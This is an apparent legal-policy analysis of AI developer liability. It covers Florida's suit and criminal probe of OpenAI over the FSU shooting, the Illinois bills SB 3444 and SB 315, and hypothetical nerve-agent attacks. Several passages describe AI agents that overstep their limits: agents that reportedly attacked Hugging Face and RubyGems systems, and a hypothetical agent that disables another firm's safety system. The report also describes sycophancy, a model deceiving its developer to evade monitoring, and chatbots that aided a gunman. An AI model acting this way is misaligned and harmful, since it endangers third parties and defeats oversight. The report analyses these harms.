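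The US Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in the example is 50 times the compensation. The court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and Weil's awards would be based on harm that hasn't happened to anyone. A state legislature could authorize the awards but couldn't remove these limits.

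Economists would also object that a developer that pays for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit might withhold a valuable system. If a medical model saved 1,000 lives and caused 10 deaths, the developer would pay for every death, while most of the benefit would go to the patients it saved. Governments can respond with subsidies or patents, as they do for new drugs, but this problem is a reason to be careful about applying Weil's rule to every AI system.

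Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. A Rhode Island Senate bill introduced in 2025, S 358, uses a narrower form of strict liability. It would make a developer compensate injured people who weren't using its model when the model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it. The rule would apply only when the user neither intended the conduct nor could reasonably have expected it. For example, a company might ask an AI agent to cut its costs, and the agent might disable another firm's safety system on its own initiative. Workers injured at the other firm could then recover damages from the developer without showing what the developer had done wrong in training the model.

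### Florida's civil suit

Florida's lawsuit of 1 June 2026 seeks a similar result under existing state laws. EPIC welcomed it for that reason, arguing in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that "No law has an AI exemption".

Four of the ten counts in Florida's lawsuit rest on the state's consumer-protection statute. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, a claim for conduct that harms the community's health or safety. All but the fraud count also name Sam Altman personally. The state alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and released the model GPT-4o without enough safety review.

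The Florida Attorney General's Office uses both main tests for a design defect. It argues that ordinary users wouldn't expect a chatbot to "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence", and that the dangers outweigh the benefits. The state may have trouble showing that the chatbot acted "proactively", because most of the answers to Ikner that Uthmeier has described responded to direct questions. The state also counts human extinction among the dangers, citing OpenAI's own warnings. Those warnings might help show that executives took the risks seriously, but a claim for damages requires an injury that has already happened.

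The alternative designs in the complaint are vague. One is a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" the state describes. Another is that OpenAI should have followed its scientists' recommendations on testing and kept its safety teams, but that criticizes the company's conduct and fits the negligence count better. The widow who sued over the Florida State shooting, by contrast, proposes a specific feature. PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that she wants guardrails that would alert someone when police may need to investigate a plan for imminent harm.

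OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood said the company's safeguards for minors already include parental controls, a tool that predicts a user's age, and a more protective experience for anyone whose age is uncertain, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. These features help OpenAI show that it is careful now. But if OpenAI added them after an injury and then disputed that they had been feasible earlier, the plaintiff could use them as evidence that OpenAI could have added them sooner.

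The consumer-protection counts are probably the state's safest. To prove deception, Florida has to show that OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, but it doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The product counts are more awkward because the state is suing over injuries to "Florida's general public", while product liability claims normally belong to the people who were hurt. Public nuisance claims have a mixed record against companies that sell lawful products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had extended nuisance law too far.

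OpenAI first tried to move the case out of state court, arguing that it was a federal matter because one of the consumer-protection counts relies on violations of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). On 10 July the state asked her to send the case back, saying it was using COPPA only to show that OpenAI had broken Florida law.

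The state won that argument in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal court found that it had no jurisdiction and that "complete preemption" didn't apply. Under that rule, a state claim counts as a federal one if federal law displaces state law thoroughly enough. The decision settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA overrides part of the state's claim.

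### The request to stop new models

On 28 September, with the case back in Highlands County, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction while the case continues. He wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wants to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from using first-person language or prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

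The state cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into or attacked other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems. It also argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly supported restrictions of this kind and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

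OpenAI can support regulation of all developers and still oppose this order, which would bind only OpenAI while its competitors kept building. The pause helps the state show that OpenAI considers the danger real, but it also lets OpenAI argue that the order is unnecessary.

A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win, would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, has no other adequate remedy, such as damages, and the injunction would serve the public interest. The requests about children and advertising follow directly from the June complaint. The request about new models is harder to connect to it, because the complaint is mostly about what ChatGPT tells people, while the newer incidents involve agents attacking computers. A county circuit judge would also have to decide which guardrails were good enough and who counted as independent. The judge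 could grant the narrower requests and refuse the one about new models. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

On 16 November, California also sued OpenAI under existing law. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

In the private suits over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", in Law360's summary. Courts developed product liability for physical goods that leave a factory in a fixed form. ChatGPT can give two people different answers to the same question, and its answers also depend on the rest of the conversation. OpenAI can also change the system overnight, which raises the question of which version a jury would be judging.

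Courts have also treated information differently from goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate what they picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm that helps judges decide whom to release before trial wasn't a product under New Jersey law.

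The best reply to the argument that a chatbot's answers change is that a jury can judge the system by its behavior over many conversations. An expert could run the same dangerous conversation 1,000 times. If the chatbot gave harmful advice 80 times, but only twice when the test was repeated with a different safety filter, the difference would be evidence about the design even though no single answer was predictable. Developers already test their models this way. The test requires the old version of the chatbot, which a court can order the developer to keep.

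In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and said the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". A tendency to agree too much with users is a feature of the whole model, like a car's tendency to pull to the left. Florida's complaint links GPT-4o to several deaths and other harms, and claims that the alleged British Columbia attacker used it.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, the federal judge allowed product liability claims over defects in the Character.AI app, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. The same distinction could work for other chatbots. It would allow a product liability claim over a missing age check but not over an offensive opinion. An answer explaining which ammunition fits a gun is harder to classify, because a plaintiff could blame either the information or the missing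 safeguard.

Florida has made this argument slightly harder for itself. In its complaint, the state calls ChatGPT a product in the product liability counts but an online service in the count that relies on COPPA, which covers websites and online services. OpenAI will probably point this out, but the state can answer that the same app may be a service for privacy law and a product for injury law, since the two have different purposes.

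### Free speech

The Constitution limits lawsuits as well as criminal laws, because an order to pay damages can suppress speech as effectively as a fine. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), a friend-of-the-court brief that the free-speech organization FIRE submitted in the Garcia case, describes civil liability as a possible threat to First Amendment rights. Character Technologies' lawyers compared the suit with earlier ones that blamed music, films and video games for injuries, according to the Daily Journal. They cited a case about Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", in which a California court rejected claims by the parents of a young man who killed himself after listening to it.

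Readers have free-speech rights too. If developers had to pay damages whenever someone misused an accurate answer, they might make their chatbots refuse lawful questions. Uthmeier's proposed criminal law might have the same effect.

The judge in Garcia left open whether the First Amendment applies. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that welcomed the ruling, therefore goes too far when it says the ruling means that the First Amendment "does not apply here". The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

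The same dispute has reached the Florida State litigation, where the widow told the federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her argument is stronger against the lack of an alert than against the chatbot's answers, because a court could require a chatbot to flag a likely murder plan without forbidding it to discuss guns. The free-speech objection is serious if a developer is held liable for accurate information its chatbot gives, but much weaker if liability depends on age checks, memory settings or systems for detecting threats.

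### The gunman's own decision

OpenAI's other main defense is that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal misuses factual information. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) supports this defense by arguing that someone determined to attack could have found the same facts elsewhere. It also questions whether Ikner's prompts should have raised an alarm, since most people who contemplate suicide never shoot anyone, and a student might ask about a campus shooting out of fear.

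Under Florida law, a defendant can be liable for harm even when someone else's crime caused it. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown attacker shot a man in a Walmart parking lot, and the jury held the store and the property's owner liable for poor security. The Florida Supreme Court refused to let them reduce their share by blaming the gunman. In 2023 the legislature changed that rule for property owners, so juries must now consider the attacker's share of the fault, but victims can still sue over crimes that better security would have prevented.

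The comparison helps the widow only if a better chatbot would probably have prevented the shooting. A claim about a missing alert avoids the objection that Ikner could have found the information elsewhere, but it depends on more steps. The system would have had to flag the conversation, an employee to take it seriously, and police to find Ikner in time. Ikner asked some of his most worrying questions only hours before the attack. If his earlier messages looked harmless, the widow may not be able to prove that an alert would have saved her husband.

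Causation is easier to prove when a chatbot encourages the harm over weeks. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was spying on him before he killed her and himself. A California state court has combined a related suit by the mother's estate with a dozen other cases against OpenAI. Plaintiffs in such cases can argue that the chatbot helped create the motive, which they couldn't say of a reference book.

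### Small companies

At the Illinois hearing, Zach Kahn of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, argued that state-by-state rules and broad strict liability could hurt startups most. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored HB 4705, replied that carmakers of every size have to install seat belts. Kahn agreed that core safety rules were important but still opposed broad strict liability.

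Didech's comparison works better for a specific safety requirement than for HB 5044. A startup can find out what a seat belt costs and install one, but it can't predict what a jury will call a defect. Insurance against that uncertainty may be expensive. A $200,000 policy, for example, would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million a year but would be a negligible expense for OpenAI.

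But injured people need protection from small companies as much as from large ones. A startup with 5,000 users can make a companion app that encourages suicide, and it may have fewer staff checking for that danger. An exemption for small firms would leave victims to pay for the harm themselves. It would also give investors a reason to put the riskiest products in the smallest companies.

The stronger version of Kahn's argument concerns startups that build their apps on someone else's model. Suppose a three-person company licenses a model from a large developer, adds a tutoring app and sells it to schools. If a pupil gets instructions for hurting herself from the app, the startup is the chatbot's provider, though it can't retrain the model or inspect its weights. Under established product law, the family can sue the seller, and the seller can often recover the money from the manufacturer of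 the defective part. A chatbot statute could preserve the seller's right to recover and prevent large developers from removing it in their licensing contracts, which startups have little power to negotiate.

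## What each rule would do in the same cases

Supporters of the four positions often have different events in mind. Florida's prosecutors are thinking of murders on a campus, while the Illinois bills mostly concern disasters such as nerve gas attacks. Applying the rules to the same facts makes their conflicts easier to see.

The three cases are the Florida State University shooting and two hypothetical attacks. In each hypothetical attack, a man asks a frontier model how to make a nerve agent, gets expert help and releases the gas on a crowded train. The smaller attack kills 60 people and seriously injures 20, and the larger one kills 120.

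The developer in both gas attacks is a large company that was careless but not reckless. It promised in its published safety plan to test what the model would reveal about chemical weapons, and it ran the tests, but only in English. The attacker wrote in another language, where the safeguards were much weaker. A careful developer would have checked for this, but nobody at the company suspected a problem. Florida and Illinois law would rarely govern the same deaths, so suppose each rule is in force where the attacks happen.

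### The Florida State shooting

Florida's principals statute already covers the shooting, but only prosecutors can bring the case, and they would have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the shooting. No public evidence suggests that anyone did. If prosecutors won, the families might receive some money, because Florida courts normally order a convicted defendant to pay restitution for the victims' losses.

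Uthmeier's proposed law would come too late to apply to this shooting. The outcome of a similar future case would depend on the standard of fault, which his office hasn't specified. In September he asked what "intentionality" there was and how aware executives had been, WLRN reports, so he may want prosecutors to prove fault. But he also promised penalties for companies "when their chatbots break the law", according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. That could mean the chatbot's behavior alone would be enough to penalize a company.

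Even if Florida had adopted SB 3444 before the attack, the families could still have sued OpenAI for negligence, as they can now. The bill's liability shield required 100 deaths or serious injuries, and by the state's count the gunman killed or wounded eight people.

The shooting would not have been a reportable incident under SB 315 either. The act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody is known to have stolen the model's weights, the casualties were far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50, and there is no sign that the model deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. The fourth kind is "loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury. The act doesn't define "loss of control", but ChatGPT was doing what OpenAI built it to do when it answered a customer's questions. A lawyer could still argue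 that a chatbot is out of control when it gives a gunman advice its maker would not want it to give.

Uthmeier says OpenAI should have warned the authorities. SB 315 would require a warning within 24 hours, but only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that noticed a user planning to shoot eight people would have no duty under the bill to tell anyone.

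The families can bring product liability claims themselves. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the two men killed, sued OpenAI on 10 May 2026, according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and negligent entrustment, which plaintiffs usually bring against someone who hands a dangerous object to a person unfit to have it. They want compensation and, on some claims, punitive damages. Their complaint quotes a ChatGPT response telling the user that three or more deaths, or five to six victims in total, are often enough for national headlines.

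The family must prove that ChatGPT is a product, that it was defective and that the defect contributed to the death. According to CyberScoop, they argue in their complaint that Ikner's questions, taken together, pointed to a plan to cause harm, possibly at his own university. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

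A newer ChatGPT feature may help the family show that a warning was feasible. Rinkerman describes Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. An adult user can name a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. The feature is optional and covers only danger to the user. Still, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could build a system to flag worrying conversations for human review.

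### The attack with 60 deaths

Prosecutors could not convict the developer as a principal in the gas attack, because nobody at the company intended it. Ordinary carelessness also falls short of the culpable negligence that Florida requires for manslaughter. The number of deaths changes neither result. Under Uthmeier's proposal, the developer would be guilty if the law required no fault, but not if it required recklessness.

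The shield in SB 3444 would not apply, because only 80 people died or were seriously injured, and the threshold is 100. The bill counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 more serious injuries would have been enough. It doesn't define a serious injury, so after an attack close to the threshold, the developer's lawyers would have reason to argue that more survivors were seriously injured, and the survivors' lawyers to play down their clients' injuries.

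SB 315 would apply, because the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon and the casualties exceeded 50. The developer would have to report the attack within 72 hours. It might owe no penalty, since it had followed its own plan and an auditor would probably have confirmed this. If it failed to report the attack, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation (about $17,000 per death), none of which would go to the families.

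SB 315 might not apply if the attacker could have found the same information somewhere other than an AI model. SB 3444 has no such exception, so it could have shielded a developer from liability for a kind of harm that SB 315 would not require the developer to plan for.

Under strict product liability, the families would have to prove a defect but not carelessness. They could argue that the safeguards were defective because they failed in another language, and that the developer could have extended its safety training to more languages. The developer would blame the attacker, but it had tested whether its model would help with chemical weapons, so it would struggle to argue that this kind of misuse was unforeseeable. If courts awarded a hypothetical $5 million for each death, the developer would owe $300 million, plus compensation for the injured.

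If the attacker used another company's app built on the model, the families could try to bring product liability claims against the model's developer as the maker of a component. Rinkerman notes that the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed such claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component of the chatbot.

### The attack with 120 deaths

The developer did nothing differently in the larger attack, so the results under the principals statute, Uthmeier's proposal and SB 315 stay the same, but the result under SB 3444 changes.

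Under ordinary negligence law, the families would argue that the developer owed the public reasonable care when it released a model that could help make weapons. They would say it breached that duty by testing only in English, and that better tests would have led it to fix the safeguards. They might lose, especially on causation, but a jury could hear the case. If they won, damages at the same hypothetical $5 million per death would total $600 million.

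SB 3444 would end that case. Once the developer showed that it had met the bill's conditions, the families could win only by proving that it had caused the attack intentionally or recklessly, which it hadn't on these facts. The bill would also block strict product liability, because under the Illinois General Assembly's text a qualifying developer "shall not be held liable". The developer would owe the families nothing, though under the same bill it could owe $300 million for the smaller attack.

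In the table, "casualties" means deaths and serious injuries combined.

| Rule | Florida State shooting | 60 deaths (hypothetical) | 120 deaths (hypothetical) | Who can act, and what they must prove | What victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's principals statute | Applies, but no public evidence of intent | No conviction without intent | No conviction without intent | Prosecutors must prove a crime, help and intent | Restitution after a conviction |
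| Uthmeier's proposal | Too late to apply | Depends on the standard of fault | Depends on the standard of fault | Prosecutors must prove that the AI took part in a crime; fault unspecified | Possible restitution after a conviction |
| SB 3444 | No shield: at most 8 casualties | No shield: 80 casualties | Shield applies | The developer must show that it met the conditions; victims can defeat the shield by proving intent or recklessness | Nothing from a careless developer if the shield applies |
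| SB 315 | Not reportable | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | The attorney general must prove a violation | Nothing under the act, but other claims survive |
| Strict product liability | Applies if ChatGPT is a product | Applies if the model is a product | Applies, unless SB 3444 blocks it | Victims must prove a defect and causation | Damages, up to what the developer can pay |

### If the chatbot were a person

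Uthmeier and SB 3444 both compare an AI's conduct to a person's. Uthmeier has said that a person who gave Ikner the same answers would face a murder charge. According to The Capitolist, he acknowledged in September that a chatbot cannot be charged, "but the corporation that designed it, trained it ..."

SB 3444 also includes a test of whether a model's conduct would be a crime if a human had done it, including aiding and abetting someone else's crime. Its test is easier to meet than Uthmeier's because it includes crimes of negligence, while a principal in murder must have intended the murder. Uthmeier treats meeting the test as a reason to prosecute the company, but under SB 3444 meeting it could bring the harm within the bill's liability shield.

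Suppose a gunman shoots 100 people with a chatbot's help. SB 3444 does not list guns among its weapons, so the developer could claim the shield only by arguing that its chatbot had committed or aided a crime without meaningful human intervention. Prosecutors could then quote that argument against the developer. The victims' lawyers, who would normally emphasize the chatbot's role, would have to reply that the chatbot had only answered questions or that the gunman had directed it.

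The two sides draw different conclusions from the fact that no employee committed the crime. Uthmeier thinks the company should answer for its software as it would for an employee. A supporter of the shield would say the company should not have to pay for the harm if nobody there chose it or knowingly ignored the danger. SB 315 makes the same comparison for murder, assault, extortion and theft, but only to define what developers must plan for and report.

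### How much fault to require

In the gas attacks, the outcome depends largely on how each rule treats a careless developer. Carelessness is enough for a negligence claim, and strict product liability doesn't require even that. But carelessness alone is not enough to convict a developer under the principals statute or to overcome SB 3444's liability shield.

Workplace accidents provide some evidence on what happens when liability no longer depends on fault. Early in the twentieth century, American states replaced most negligence suits by injured workers with workers' compensation, which required employers to pay for injuries at work even if they had not been careless, but limited the payments. James Chelius's *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976) found that deaths from machinery fell after the change, but Price Fishback's *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987)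 found that deaths in coal mines rose.

Fishback's explanation was that miners worked in scattered underground rooms where managers could rarely supervise them, and that more generous compensation gave them less reason to slow down and take precautions. That explanation hardly applies to a gas attack, because train passengers can't prevent one and compensating their families would not make the passengers careless. The developer controls the tests and safeguards, so the machinery result is probably the better guide. The coal result is more relevant when a chatbot's user can check the answer before acting on it.

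Similar evidence about AI will be hard to get by comparing states. Developers generally release the same model nationwide, so strict liability in one large state could make the model safer, or delay its release, in every state. Researchers could compare developers' behavior before and after a change in the law, but the technology would be changing at the same time.

Courts and legislatures can settle some of the legal uncertainty sooner. Law360 reported that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the shooting suits, and the ruling could decide whether that court treats ChatGPT as a product. A legislature could also answer that question by statute. In February, Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, introduced a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). It covers claims against developers for defective designs, inadequate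 warnings and broken express warranties. Neither a ruling nor a statute would settle the moral question of whether a merely careless company deserves a criminal conviction.

### How large the harm must be

SB 315 treats the 60-death attack as a catastrophe that developers must plan for and report, but the attack is too small for SB 3444's shield. The bills also measure property damage differently. SB 315 excludes losses in share value, while SB 3444 counts "damages to rights in property" without that exclusion. A developer might therefore have argued that SB 3444's shield applied to a $1 billion fall in share prices caused by its model's criminal conduct.

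Evidence from industrial pollution gives some reason to think a shield would weaken deterrence, though its supporters can argue that the effect would be small because no company could pay for the worst disasters anyway. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 percent, apparently because of lower spending on pollution control rather than increased production. But pollution happens every year and AI catastrophes may never happen, so we can infer little about AI developers from the size of the effect.

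Large liabilities can create the opposite problem. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. A small company can do dangerous work and go bankrupt if someone sues. Training a frontier model costs too much for most small companies, but a large developer could put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

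Compulsory insurance would partly solve this, and good evidence from underground fuel tanks supports it. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, 2011) found that leaks fell by more than 20 percent after Michigan stopped paying for cleanups from a state fund and station owners had to rely on private insurance. Insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced or closed them.

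An insurer can ask how old a tank is and what it is made of, and it has records of thousands of leaks. It has much less information for judging the risk of a frontier model. If insurers began selling developers substantial cover for catastrophes, and charged less to those that tested more thoroughly, much of the argument for a shield would disappear. If no insurer would sell such cover at an affordable price, the case for a cap or a public compensation fund would be stronger, though it would not follow that victims should get nothing.

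### Who should be able to sue

After the 60-death attack, the families could sue for negligence or a defective product, but only the attorney general could enforce SB 315. Allowing private lawsuits to enforce it would compensate victims without depending on an official's priorities. It could also produce many weak claims over paperwork, especially if the law offered a fixed payment for each violation.

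Illinois already allows private enforcement of one technology law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such suit, and most of the money went to Illinois users. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce. The state filed its first case under that law in 2022, more than a decade after it took effect. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion.

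The Texas settlement shows that a state can win a large sum without private lawsuits, and that a law can go unenforced for years. In Illinois, by contrast, private lawsuits exposed companies to potentially enormous damages for repeated scans of the same person, and in 2024 the legislature limited what each person could recover. A private right of action for AI catastrophes could avoid that problem by requiring an actual injury, since its main purpose would be to compensate people who were hurt.

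Enforcement under SB 315 should help settle this dispute. If the attorney general pursues serious violations promptly, private lawsuits would add little deterrence, though victims would still need another way to get compensation. If it is mainly journalists or employees who expose violations and the state does nothing, the case for letting injured people enforce the act would be much stronger.

### Payment afterwards or checks beforehand

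Studies of medicine differ on how well the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospital patients generally became less safe after five states capped some malpractice damages. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) found that at American military hospitals, care for active-duty personnel, who could not sue, cost about 5 percent less, with no measurable harm to their health. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore prevent some injuries but also lead to precautions that do little good.

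The evidence that inspections can prevent harm is stronger. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which let researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that weren't inspected. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces. But those inspectors worked for the government and enforced established safety rules, whereas SB 315's auditors will work for the developers and check plans that the developers wrote.

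An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to SB 315. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and their factories then polluted less.

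Illinois could copy much of this. SB 315 already lets the state's emergency management agency charge large developers for the cost of running the act, so the legislature could also have it collect the audit fees and assign the auditors. That would make the audits more reliable, but it would not have prevented either gas attack, because the developer had done everything it had promised in its plan. An outside tester who tried the model in several languages might have found the weakness. Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI has a similar aim.

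Liability and checks can also work together. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to hire good testers, and their reports help a jury judge what the developer could have prevented. A liability shield weakens that incentive, while SB 315 leaves it in place.

It may be hard to learn how well the Illinois audits work. The state's annual incident summaries won't name the companies, so unless the state shares the underlying reports with researchers, they will struggle to tell whether developers with good audits have fewer incidents.

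## How far the Florida case influenced lawmaking

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI probably led to one proposal, from the attorney general who was running it, but there is no direct evidence that it changed a law in any state. OpenAI disowned the Illinois liability shield about three weeks after the investigation opened, and both Illinois chambers passed SB 315 before the end of May. There is little evidence that the investigation pushed the company to do so or made the legislators act faster.

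### The order of events

| 2026 | Florida | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 February | | Legislators introduce SB 3261, SB 3444 and HB 5044 |
| 13 March | Regular session ends without a House vote on the governor's AI bill | |
| 9 April | Uthmeier announces a general inquiry into OpenAI | Senate subcommittee hears SB 3444 and SB 3261 |
| 14 April | | Politico reports that SB 3444's sponsor expects to drop sweeping liability relief |
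| 15 April | Governor adds AI to a special session | |
| 21 April | Prosecutors open the criminal investigation | |
| 28 April | Senate passes the AI bill again; House refuses to consider it | |
| 4 May | | House hearing on HB 5044 and HB 4705 |
| 11–15 May | | Edly-Allen files the new SB 315; OpenAI disowns the shield |
| 21 and 27 May | | Senate, then House, pass SB 315 |
| 1 June | State sues OpenAI | |
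| 6 July | | Governor signs SB 315 |
| 8 September | Uthmeier proposes criminal penalties for AI companies | |

The dates can't show that one event caused another, but they rule out Florida's case as the reason anyone wrote SB 3444. The bill was two months old when Uthmeier announced his first inquiry, and it had been with the AI and social media subcommittee since 18 February, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

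The criminal investigation also cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic took opposing sides. Fortune (2026) described their disagreement on 17 April, four days before the investigation opened.

By then the liability shield, SB 3444, also looked unlikely to pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Wired that its chances were slim, in remarks that Miller reproduced on 10 April, and experts told Fortune much the same a week later. Senator Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, had already written the email in which he all but gave up on sweeping liability relief.

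Uthmeier's general inquiry could have influenced Cunningham, since it was five days old when Politico reported his email. But Wired revealed OpenAI's support for the shield on the same day as Uthmeier's announcement, and Illinois readers were talking about the Wired article. One of them wrote under Miller's post the next morning that it was "breaking through online". None of the comments there mentioned Florida. A handful of comments proves little, but Cunningham didn't mention Florida either when he gave his own explanation, which was that Illinois has long held corporations responsible for negligence.

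### What Illinois lawmakers and witnesses cited

At the April hearings, senators discussed nearly 50 bills. Wisor told them that at least seven families had sued AI companies after children died by suicide, Cutinello reports. He added that advanced AI had enabled several cyberattacks in the past year, and that at least three leading developers had said their models might help novices build biological weapons.

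One bill resembled Uthmeier's complaint about ChatGPT's answers. Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, wanted companies to be liable when a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information led to physical or financial harm. She spoke about children who had become dependent on AI companions and consumers who might lose their savings by following bad advice, according to Cutinello and to Schweikert (2026), in *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*. Edly-Allen cited social media, which she thought government had failed to regulate in time.

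Anyone speaking on 9 April was unlikely to cite Florida's investigation, since Uthmeier announced his first inquiry that day. The hearings in May are a better test of its influence because the criminal investigation was national news by then.

Representative Didech said at a House hearing that chatbots had "resulted in the death of children", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *State lawmakers want to rein in artificial intelligence. Here's how* (2026). The attorney general's office supported HB 5044 because of harm from false information. When Senate Democrats presented their bills on 13 May, Cunningham said they were acting because Congress was doing little and California and New York had already passed laws. Schweikert reports him saying that those two states and Illinois would together cover about 40 percent of the American AI market. Senator Laura Ellman spoke about teenagers who had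 harmed themselves after confiding in a chatbot.

*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Wisor's warning about biological weapons came up again before the Senate vote. In the House, Didech said SB 315 addressed "the most catastrophic risks". House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch later said the law would keep Illinois from becoming a "21st century Wild West", according to *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*. None of these published remarks mentions Florida or the shooting.

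The bills are a better guide to the case's influence than the speeches. Negotiators rewrote SB 315 while the criminal investigation was under way, but they did not require companies to tell the police about users who seemed to be planning a murder. The final law would not have applied to the Florida State shooting. Schweikert's account of SB 316 mentions procedures for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, but none for threats against other people.

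Legislators may still have considered the case. News reports quote only a few minutes of the long April hearings, and Illinois Democrats had little to gain from crediting a Florida Republican, even if his investigation had made them more anxious to act. But SB 315 passed by such wide margins that any members the case persuaded probably didn't decide the result. The case could have mattered more to whether the leadership called the bill for a vote, but there is no public evidence either way.

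### Gong-Gershowitz's proposal

If the case influenced anything in Illinois, it was most likely HB 5044, which would treat chatbots as products. Its sponsor, Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, led the House Democrats' working group on AI. On 12 May, the Chicago Sun-Times reported that her bill would also make chatbots liable if a criminal used them to commit wrongdoing. That sounds like a civil version of Uthmeier's theory, and the article appeared three weeks after he opened the criminal investigation.

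The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), as introduced, makes a provider liable for "any injury it causes a user through the use of its chatbot", even if the provider took all reasonable care. The injured user can sue for damages, an injunction and attorney's fees. The bill doesn't mention criminals. On an ordinary reading, people shot by a ChatGPT user are not users and could not sue under it. The gunman, who was wounded by police, might have a better claim to be covered than his victims, which was presumably not intended.

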